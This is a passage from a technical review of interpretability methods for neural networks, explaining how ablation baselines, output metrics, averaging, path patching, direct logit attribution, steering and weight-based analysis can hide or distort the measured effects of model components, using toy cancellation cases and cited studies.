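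Their result concerns correlations in samples, whereas a researcher with access to a network can intervene and compute the effect on a given input almost exactly. Sampling error comes only from the choice of prompts. But researchers still discard parts whose effects fall below a cut-off, which causes the same problem as the statistician's threshold. Mueller makes this point against the suggestion that continuous effects avoid the philosophers' puzzles. Methods that begin with continuous scores usually end by sorting parts into those in the circuit and those outside it.

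Holly Andersen raised a different objection in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (2013). The measure-zero argument treats the strengths of effects as random draws, but many of them are not random in evolved systems. Selection favours mechanisms that keep quantities such as body temperature steady by offsetting disturbances. For example, a drop in air temperature cools the body but also triggers shivering, which warms it. The better the mechanism works, the weaker the correlation between air and body temperature. We should therefore expect near-cancellation in such systems, and Andersen points out that it causes the same trouble for inference as exact cancellation.

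Training may similarly select for balance, though no cited experiment settles this and what follows is inference. Training adjusts weights to bring the output closer to a target, so it constrains the sum of the contributions but leaves the individual terms fairly free. For example, suppose two adjustable contributions, u and w, should add up to 0 but start at u = 3 and w = 0. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. Here the two influences are equal, so u and w fall by the same amount at every step until u is 1.5 and w is −1.5. They then cancel exactly, even though the simplest solution would have been to set u to zero. This cancellation doesn't require a coincidence, because gradient descent stops wherever the sum is right.

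Weight decay, which many developers use, pushes in the other direction by shrinking all weights slightly at each step. In this example it would gradually shrink both contributions to zero, since neither does anything useful. The pair would be more likely to survive if u were needed on some inputs and had to be offset on others. Training can also favour redundancy. Yetman notes that dropout, which switches off random units during training, is partly meant to encourage it. The measure-zero argument depends on the strengths being unrelated to one another, but training sets them all together to serve one objective. This undermines the argument, though it doesn't imply that most features in a trained network cancel.

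Kramár and colleagues found high ratios of direct to total effect, which is consistent with this account. But the ratios come from parts whose effects attribution patching had estimated badly, so they are weak evidence of how common such ratios are.

### Suppressor variables

Sometimes exact cancellation is the best solution to a task. Let a model receive two inputs, and let its target be the signal:

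x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

output = x₁ − x₂

The output equals the signal on every input. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. It contains no information about the target, but the model cannot remove the noise from x₁ without it. The table shows the four possible inputs when the signal is +1 or −1 and the noise is +2 or −2, independently and with equal probability.

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Output without x₂ |
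|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Whatever the signal, x₂ is equally likely to be +2 or −2, so its correlation with the target is zero. A researcher who screens features by correlation, or who trains a small classifier to predict the target from x₂ alone, will discard it. Gradient times activation gives x₂ a score of −2 or +2 on each input, twice the size of the output. Removing x₂ gives the output the wrong sign on two of the four inputs, so if the sign is the model's answer, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. But the four changes in the output are +2, −2, +2 and −2, which average to zero, so ablation misses x₂ if the researcher averages the signed changes instead of measuring accuracy.

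The noise reaches the output through x₁ with a strength of +1 and through x₂ with a strength of −1, so the two paths cancel and changing the noise does not change the output. The output still depends on x₂, even though x₂ consists entirely of noise, so carrying only irrelevant information does not make an input irrelevant.

Whether a high score for x₂ is an error depends on what the score is used for. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites work that counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that standard the score is a false positive, and it would mislead a doctor looking for causes of a disease or an auditor looking for a shortcut that the model has learned. The same score is correct for a researcher who wants to know how the model computes its answer. Clark and colleagues argue that "correcting" a model that uses a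 feature only for suppression would be unnecessary and could make it worse. They add that a model that predicts reoffending might use race or sex solely to remove the influence of those attributes from its prediction, which could be desirable.

Clark and colleagues studied what drives attribution scores in practice by training image classifiers on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped predict the label. In the second, the watermark appeared on half the images of each kind, so it didn't predict the label but could act as a suppressor, since a good model might learn to subtract it from the picture underneath. The third had no watermarks. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the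 watermark, and measured the importance each method assigned to the watermarked area relative to the average for the whole image.

The models had learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on test images of the same kind, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Models trained with the balanced watermark scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test images. The attribution scores hardly reflected this difference. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of which data the model was trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, while whether it had been informative or balanced during training explained only 2% to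 3%.

The attribution methods gave the balanced watermark less importance in models trained with it than in models trained without watermarks. If suppression were the main cause of the high scores, the watermark should have been much more important in the models trained with it. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow salience, that is, visually prominent properties such as brightness and sharp edges. When they reversed the colour coding, so that darker pixels had the larger numbers, three of the five methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, although the picture was unchanged. One of the three did so only for models trained on watermarked images. A second experiment, on the brightness of 30,000 images of animals and vehicles, also pointed to salience.

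This is good evidence that a high attribution score does not show that a feature is a suppressor or that it is informative. It is consistent with the arithmetic of x₁ − x₂, where the score for x₂ follows from the weights. The experiment did not establish whether the models subtracted the watermark, and it tested only the input pixels of one type of image network, not features inside a language model. A watermark can also be salient and still influence the output. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean test images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so the watermark affected their answers even though they had never learned to use it.

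## How the baseline, the metric and averaging can hide an effect

A part can also score zero because of how a researcher measures it, even when nothing inside the network cancels. In every removal experiment, the researcher chooses a baseline (the value that replaces the removed part), a metric for the change in output, and a way to combine the results from many prompts. Each choice can hide a real effect or create one that has little to do with what the part normally does.

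### What each baseline removes

Cases A to D used a baseline of zero on a single input. With several inputs, different baselines can give different answers. In the table below, a part has the value u, and the score is the average squared change in the output when a researcher replaces u with the baseline. Where u has two possible values, they are equally common. The last column uses the constant baseline that gives the lowest score.

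| Value of u | Output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 3 | 10 + u | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or −3 | 10 + u | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 or −3 | 10 + max(u, −u) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives 9 for every network, although u does something different in each. When u is always 3, it adds the same amount to every output. Mean and resample ablation both replace that 3 with another 3, so they cannot detect this contribution. When the output is 10 + max(u, −u), it is 13 whether u is 3 or −3. Zero and mean ablation both replace u with 0, a value it never takes, and the output drops to 10. Resample ablation replaces u with 3 or −3, so the output stays at 13, which correctly shows that the sign of u does not affect it.

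Whether the zeros for a constant u are mistakes depends on what the researcher wants to explain. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation if the John-and-Mary circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and studies only which name it predicts.

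Miller and colleagues show how the baseline can change which connections count as part of a circuit. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. In an earlier test, three automated search methods were marked wrong for leaving out such connections, because the answer key assumed zero ablation while the methods used resampling. After Miller and colleagues changed the key to match and made all three methods ablate individual connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

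Unnatural values can also cause disruption of their own. Zhang and Nanda corrupted a John-and-Mary prompt in two ways, by swapping one name for the other and by adding random noise to the vector that represents the repeated name. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, they show the same pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. With noise, one early head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it.

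An informal 2026 experiment on one layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of baseline can change an ablation result. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, chose a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word, and ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time to find which of them drove it. Zero ablation of head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%.

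The author attributes the result to the zero baseline, since the model had never encountered a head with no output during training. Another possibility is that the head's average output supports the feature while its variation does not, as with the constant u in the table. The mean-ablation result also doesn't prove that no head matters, because several heads may each contribute a little or compensate for one another when one is ablated. This is a single case without a resampling test, so it doesn't show how often zero and mean ablation give different results.

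### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a way to choose the replacement value, based on how well the model could have performed without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later parts of the model need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

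In one of their examples, a model must tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on one component to do so. If the component's information were missing, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Only the loss of 0.69 measures the effect of deleting the information.

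Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant a* that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, ordinary output)

L is a loss that measures how far the altered prediction is from the ordinary one, and a* is the constant replacement value with the lowest average loss. No baseline that ignores the input can give a lower average loss than a*. Such a baseline draws its replacement values from a fixed distribution, so its loss is an average of the losses for individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

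Li and Janson tested every head and MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. They attribute all of the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other baselines do. On this reading, about nine tenths of the typical component's zero-ablation loss came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

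The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which is noising with a matched prompt (here, the same sentence with different names). The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. This supports optimal ablation only if matched prompts are a good standard. Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation is the best of the earlier methods, but matched prompts are hard to construct for many tasks. For example, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later token by one position.

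The mean is the best constant if the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component, as in the table's middle row. Most later computation in a network is nonlinear, in which case the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

Optimal ablation corrects false effects but not false zeros. If zero ablation of u leaves every output unchanged, as in cases B, C and D, then the best constant must also leave them unchanged. Optimal ablation also gives a score of zero to any contribution that is the same on every input. It does not remove spoofing entirely, because there may be no neutral value to insert if a component always carries strong, exact information. Li and Janson add that optimised constants could activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

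### What each metric leaves out

Suppose that a model chooses between three tokens, and that one head adds 2 to the logits of both names.

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Without the head | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 26% |

Removing the head changes the model's top prediction from "Mary" to "the", but the logit difference between the names stays at 2. The logit difference is designed to ignore changes that affect both names equally, so an auditor who uses it to check whether the head affects the output at all would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

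Probability detects this head, and so does the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution of predictions before and after a change:

KL = sum over all tokens of P · log(P / Q)

P is a token's probability on the ordinary run, and Q is its probability after the ablation. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and here it is 0.45.

When the metric is probability, the same contribution from a head can look large or negligible depending on the rest of the network. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but one of 99% only to 99.9%.

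When the correct answer's probability is already near zero, using probability as the metric can hide negative components, which lower it further. GPT-2 small has two negative heads on the John-and-Mary task. Zhang and Nanda patched every head from the clean prompt into a corrupted one, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, a negative head had to score below −0.027. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so no head could score below −0.03. One of the two negative heads scored −0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all the names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They detected both heads in each experiment when they used logit difference instead.

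The metric can also change where an effect seems to be. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts about a named subject. The effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Logit difference can also produce false effects. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model may look like a recovery, because the model usually prefers the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt and the damage may lower that answer's logit. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that removed any preference between the two answers would bring it to 0. The patched part would then appear to restore half of the behaviour. Checking the two logits separately reveals the error.

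Accuracy is the least sensitive of these metrics. In case A, removing u lowers the logit difference from 10 to 7, but the model still gives the right answer, so accuracy does not change. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against accuracy in exploratory work, where many parts each contribute a little. KL divergence misses the least, but it also responds to changes unrelated to the task and does not show whether a part helped or hurt. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using several metrics, since calculating them takes little compute compared with running the model. Logit difference remains the standard measure, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

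### Signed and absolute averages

In case E, removing u changes the output by −3 on half the inputs and by +3 on the rest:

signed average = (−3 + 3) / 2 = 0

absolute average = (3 + 3) / 2 = 3

Both figures are correct. The signed average predicts how average performance will change if an engineer deletes the part everywhere. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) target a signed average in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* for a similar reason. They want to choose features to intervene on, so they need to know which way the intervention will move the output. But a researcher who wants to find out whether a part affects individual answers needs the absolute average.

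Signed averages cause a particular problem with mean ablation. As Guo and colleagues write it, mean ablation changes a feature's activation by r − u, where r is a fixed reference value. Suppose r is the average of u over the test prompts, and the output rises by g for every unit of u. Then:

average change in output = g × (r − average of u) = 0

Under mean ablation, the signed average of the changes in output is zero for every feature whose effect is linear with the same slope on all prompts, however steep that slope is. Averaging the squared or absolute changes avoids this problem, as does averaging the KL divergence from the ordinary run, which is never negative.

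Noise no longer averages out when a researcher averages absolute changes. Suppose a part has no effect, but each measurement contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The signed average will typically be within about 0.1 of zero over 100 prompts and within about 0.01 over 10,000, but the absolute average will stay near 0.8 however many prompts the researcher adds. Resample ablation produces errors of this kind because each replacement value is random. One remedy is to average the signed changes over many replacements for each prompt, then take the absolute value of each prompt's average before averaging across prompts.

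An absolute average also gives the same score of 3 to case E and to a part that adds 3 on every input. Reporting the signed average as well distinguishes them. *AtP*, the paper that introduced the cancellation ratio, uses absolute averages for its estimates but defines a part's true contribution as the size of its signed average effect, which is 0 in case E. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which parts to patch first, and a check against their definition would still discard u.

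Averaging over different experiments can also hide a weak result in one of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches attention heads from high-count prompts into low-count ones and the other way round, and reports the two directions separately for this reason.

### How far circuit scores move

The original study of the John-and-Mary circuit found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it, varying whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they used mean or resampled values, and whether they ablated at all token positions or only at those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original description of the circuit, with single connections and specific positions, had a median well above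 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after taking percentages. Suppose that on two prompts the full model has logit differences of 1 and 9, and the circuit has 3 and 5. Averaging first gives 4/5, or 80%. Taking percentages first gives 300% and 56%, which average 178%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by taking percentages first. A few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit failed to match the model on many prompts even though it matched on average. As in case E, an average can look right because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

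Cancelling parts make such percentages especially unstable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a circuit's faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. In case A, the full model and the empty circuit both give 10, so the formula divides by zero. If v is 2 instead of 3, the full model gives 11. A circuit with only u then gives 13 and scores 300%, while one with only v gives 8 and scores −200%.

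Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, both taken over a range of circuit sizes. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits for including helpful parts. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises circuits for doing better than the full model as well as for doing worse. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls the second measure flawed because it penalises methods that correctly identify negative components. In the example, a method that ranks u first and v last has the signs right, but the second measure penalises it because one of its circuits scores 300%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) keeps both measures. The first suits finding parts that improve performance, and the second suits explaining everything the model does, which has to include parts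 that work against the answer.

Later tests of optimal ablation on circuits have not settled which baseline is best. Li and Janson found that, with 1,000 connections kept, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than those under counterfactual ablation and 62% less than those under mean ablation. In *MIB*, attribution patching found circuits for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small with a distance of 0.03 when it used counterfactual values, but 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits. Their version of optimal ablation was also simplified. They then checked the rankings against the true connections in a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73.

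## Direct effects, amplification and weights

No choice of baseline or metric reveals u in case B, because the later part w offsets whatever value replaces u's. To find u, a researcher has to stop w from responding to changes in u, change u by more than w can offset, or read u's connections from the network's weights.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that mapped the John-and-Mary circuit. The method changes a head's output only for a chosen receiver. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they took these steps:

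1. Run the model on a John-and-Mary prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the head's output from the copy, and fix all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what reaches the receiver, which in this case is the final residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, recompute everything after it, and compare the logit difference with the ordinary one.

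On average over more than 200 pairs of prompts, patching any of three late heads greatly lowered the logit difference, and patching either of two others raised it. Those two are the negative heads that later studies used as test cases. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths from earlier heads to the attention of the first three heads, and found four earlier heads that turn this attention away from the repeated name.

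Step 2 fixes the heads but lets MLPs recompute, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. McGrath and colleagues define a direct effect more strictly, holding all later parts at their ordinary values. In case B, both versions give u a score of +3 if w is a head. If w is an MLP, it responds to the patch, and the version that fixes only heads gives u a score of 0.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. Written this way, case B becomes:

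y = 10 + u₁ − u₂

The copy u₁ goes straight to the output, and the copy u₂ goes through w. Both are 3 on the ordinary run. Setting only u₁ to zero gives 7, and setting only u₂ to zero gives 13. Setting both to zero, which is the ordinary ablation, gives 10.

The number of routes doubles with every layer that a signal can pass through or skip. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which makes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes even if each attention layer counts as one part. Researchers therefore have to guess which routes matter and test the guess. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads, which continue a repeated piece of text by copying what followed it the first time. In a two-layer model, the routes in the simplest account of these heads explained 28% of their effect on the loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%.

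The next table shows direct effects in cases A to D. In each test, the researcher sets one part to zero and holds the other at its ordinary value. The score is the ordinary output minus the output in the test.

| Case | Ordinary output | u at zero, other part held | Other part at zero, u held | Direct effect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancelling pair | 10 | 7 | 13 | u: +3, v: −3 |
| B, cancelling paths | 10 | 7 | 13 | u: +3, w: −3 |
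| C, redundant pair | 13 | 13 | 13 | u: 0, v: 0 |
| D, standby part | 13 | 10 | 13 | u: +3, v: 0 |

Direct effects reveal u in cases B and D, where removing u alone gave it a score of zero, but in case D they do not show that v would take over. They do not help in case C, because its zeros did not come from the other part responding to the removal.

Researchers can measure direct effects between two internal parts in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into small pieces and measured how strongly one piece directly affects another. An ordinary gradient mixes the direct route with all the indirect ones, so they blocked the gradient along the indirect routes and multiplied what remained by the source piece's activation. They think direct effects show most clearly what role a part plays in the network's algorithm. These effects can skip many layers through the residual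 stream.

### Direct logit attribution

For effects on the output, direct logit attribution is cheaper because it needs only one ordinary run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives the usual form, with the final rescaling held fixed. The researcher records the vector c that a part wrote to the stream, divides it by the scale σ of the final stream on that run, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ, and takes the dot product with the unembedding vector U of a token:

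contribution to the token's logit = (γ × c / σ) · U

Suppose the stream has only two entries, σ is 2, both gains are 1, and u writes the vector (4, 2), which becomes (2, 1) after rescaling. If the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John" is (2, −1), then u adds 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 to the logit difference. In case B, w writes (−4, −2) and adds −3.

The calculation leaves out everything that happens between the part and the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three resulting errors and describes them as worst for heads in early layers. The rescaling varies by token, so sizes are hard to compare between tokens. Later heads may amplify or cancel what the part wrote, and its true contribution can even have the opposite sign to the calculated one. A later MLP may also convert a vector that looks irrelevant into one that supports the answer,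 and the calculation then gives no credit to the head that wrote it.

Direct contributions to a prediction can largely cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and scored the direct contributions of its 46,080 neurons and attention channels to individual predictions. Contributions against the predicted token added up to 20 times the net contribution in this model, and to a median of seven times across 18 models. The number of components that count as important therefore depends heavily on whether signs are kept. In the model Oskin trained, the 53 strongest components reached 90% of the net total, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute values took 23,971.

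These ratios show that a part with a sizeable direct contribution is usually one of many pointing in both directions, so little can be inferred about the prediction from its score alone. They do not show that the network is full of matched pairs like u and v, because random signs also produce heavy cancellation. If 10,000 contributions of size 1 had random signs, about 5,000 would point each way and the net would typically be around 100. Oskin looked for organised opposition, in the form of groups of components that suppress a particular rival token, and found none.

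Oskin also compared the components' direct contribution scores with the effect of removing them. If the scores captured the full effect, removing a set of components would lower the predicted token's logit by the sum of their contributions. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered it by only 42% to 50% of that sum, because the remaining components changed their outputs.

### Output that later parts erase

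*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the scores were badly misleading. The model, GELU-4L, has four layers, eight attention heads per layer, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The case involves erasure, which Elhage and colleagues had called memory management because it could make room in the stream.

To track whether a head's output survives, Janiak and colleagues used a projection ratio, where b is the vector the head wrote and a is the stream at a later point:

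projection ratio = (a · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains all of b and 0 if none of it remains. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the early head and together removed a median of 91% of its output.

To test whether the third-layer heads were responding to the early head, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the information the third-layer heads copy and left everything else unchanged. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so these erasing heads behave like w in case B rather than v in case A.

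Direct logit attribution nevertheless gave the early head large scores. On one prompt, about whether something in a cupboard is on the top or at the other end, the model predicted "bottom", and the early head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then fed this head activations from 300 unrelated texts. Its score barely changed, so the head would have appeared to favour "bottom" whatever the prompt was about. The same happened on three other prompts they had designed for the purpose. When they did this to other high-scoring heads, the scores changed sharply, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

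A constant score would not be enough to dismiss the head, since a component can usefully add the same amount to every output. The erasure is stronger evidence, because on ordinary training text the erasing heads removed an average of about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution. This result comes from one head in one small model, but Oskin found a similar pattern when adding new vectors to the residual stream of a 12-layer model. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one added in the last third of the network.

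A direct effect therefore shows that a part wrote something, but not that what it wrote remained. The early head may still be useful, because other parts can use its output before the third layer removes it, but that use would be unrelated to the word "bottom". Measuring a direct effect can also put the network in an unnatural state. In case B, holding w at −3 after removing u gives an output of 7, which the network never produces by itself.

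Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. In case B, the results of the two methods together would show that a later part undoes what u writes.

### Steering a feature up and down

Instead of removing a feature, a researcher can add more of it. In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction d to the residual stream h and lets the rest of the network recompute:

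h becomes h + αd

A positive strength α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses or reverses it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used steering to study how the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character and the roles users give it. They steered each sparse autoencoder feature to plus and minus twice its highest observed activation, at every token, on 12 prompts. A second language model compared the 72 resulting texts with unsteered ones. They kept a feature only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more of the six groups.

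Danilov and colleagues preferred steering to ablation because ablation often gave false negatives. Sparse autoencoders can split one property across several features, so the others remain when a researcher ablates one. The model can also recover the information from a different token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it. Steering avoids the problem of split features because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. To address recovery from other tokens, they steered all tokens.

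The table shows what steering does in the small cases when later parts can change in response. It includes the partial version of case B, in which w offsets four fifths of u.

| Case | Ordinary output | u raised from 3 to 6 | u lowered from 3 to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancelling pair | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| B, cancelling paths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B, partial | 10.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| C, redundant pair | 13 | 13 | 10 |
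| D, standby part | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In case B, steering fails at every strength because w is always −u, so adding 100 to u subtracts 100 from w. Case D fails for the same reason, with v falling to −3 when u rises to 6. Amplification helps only where the two effects stop cancelling. If w could not go below −4, raising u to 6 would give 12 instead of 10. If v in case D were a ReLU neuron, which cannot go below zero, raising u to 6 would give 16.

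When the cancellation is partial, amplification makes the remaining effect easier to detect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. In the partial version of case B, multiplying u by 15 would raise it to 45 and the output to 19. The output would change by 8.4, compared with 0.6 when u is removed. But the same multiplication would increase another part's effect from 0.7 to 9.8, so u would pass a fixed cut-off without moving up the ranking.

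In Case C, where u and v are redundant, steering u upward has no effect while the output is at its limit. On a prompt where u and v are both zero, it raises the output, as denoising does. Steering u down to −3 also changes the output, but only because u then cancels v, which it may never do in normal operation.

### Steering beyond the normal range

A successful steering experiment shows that the network responds to a feature, but not that the feature was contributing before the intervention. In case D, for example, raising the standby part v from 0 to 3 while leaving u at 3 lifts the output to 16, although v had contributed nothing.

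Very strong steering also makes the output uninformative about the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model and checked their predictions on eleven language models. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens related to the feature rises to a peak and then falls. Steering in either direction worsens performance on ordinary text. In the limit, the logits depend only on the steering direction.

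Transformer layers rescale their input, so the output of a later part stays bounded as the steering vector grows. In a real transformer, w therefore cannot keep cancelling u, and strong enough steering will reveal u. By then, however, the logits are those that the unembedding matrix assigns to the steering direction, which a researcher could have calculated without running the model on any prompt.

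Damage can begin well before this point. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that amplifying a personality trait in Qwen2.5-7B made the text incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing it did. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their steering takes the model outside its normal range. In one experiment, they used strengths of only 0.25 and 0.5 and compared each feature with 40 random ones, which gives better evidence that an effect is specific to that feature.

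An intervention can produce the intended output through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues built a network with three ReLU units that labels an input as class A if any of them is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit. When they took a class B input and added the average difference between the classes, the label changed to A, but only because this activated the third unit, which no natural input activates.

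To find out how often this happens, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) hid similar pathways in four language models and developed a test for them. The test holds later neurons within the range they have on ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside that range. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. In that setting, the researchers had trained a direction to change the answer after excluding the directions most likely to carry it normally. The test was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, so these figures may be too low.

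A search for the direction with the largest effect can pick one side of a cancelling pair. In case A, u has an effect of 3, but u and v together have none. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In an example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. The paper attributes most cases like this to the training objective, so a larger effect is not stronger evidence that the network uses the direction.

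### Reading connections from the weights

A network's weights describe how its parts connect, including parts that are inactive on a particular input. To calculate the direct connection between two parts, a researcher takes the dot product of the direction the first part writes in and the direction the second part responds to. The result is called a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it as a separate number.

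In case B, the weights show both of u's routes to the output before anyone runs the network. The weight of −1 from u to w also indicates how strongly w will respond if u disappears. In case D, the weights show v even though it is inactive on the ordinary run.

A large weight may have no useful function. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the network has features, so the features' directions overlap, which creates connections between unrelated features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour interference weights. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

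In "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Other routes usually override it, so its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from the same token.

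Turner and colleagues scored each weight's effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's predictions. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. A weight's size was a much poorer guide to whether it could be removed with little effect on the loss. For a sample of weights, they also measured helpfulness, the increase in loss when they removed a weight. The most effective weights were all helpful, but at moderate effectiveness helpful and harmful weights were mixed together.

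Removing a virtual weight cuts one connection and leaves the source's other routes intact, so this test would detect both routes in case B. It could miss redundant connections, because removing any one of them alone has little effect. Removing 70% of the weights together did little harm, which suggests that this group contained few important ones. But about half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a very small model.

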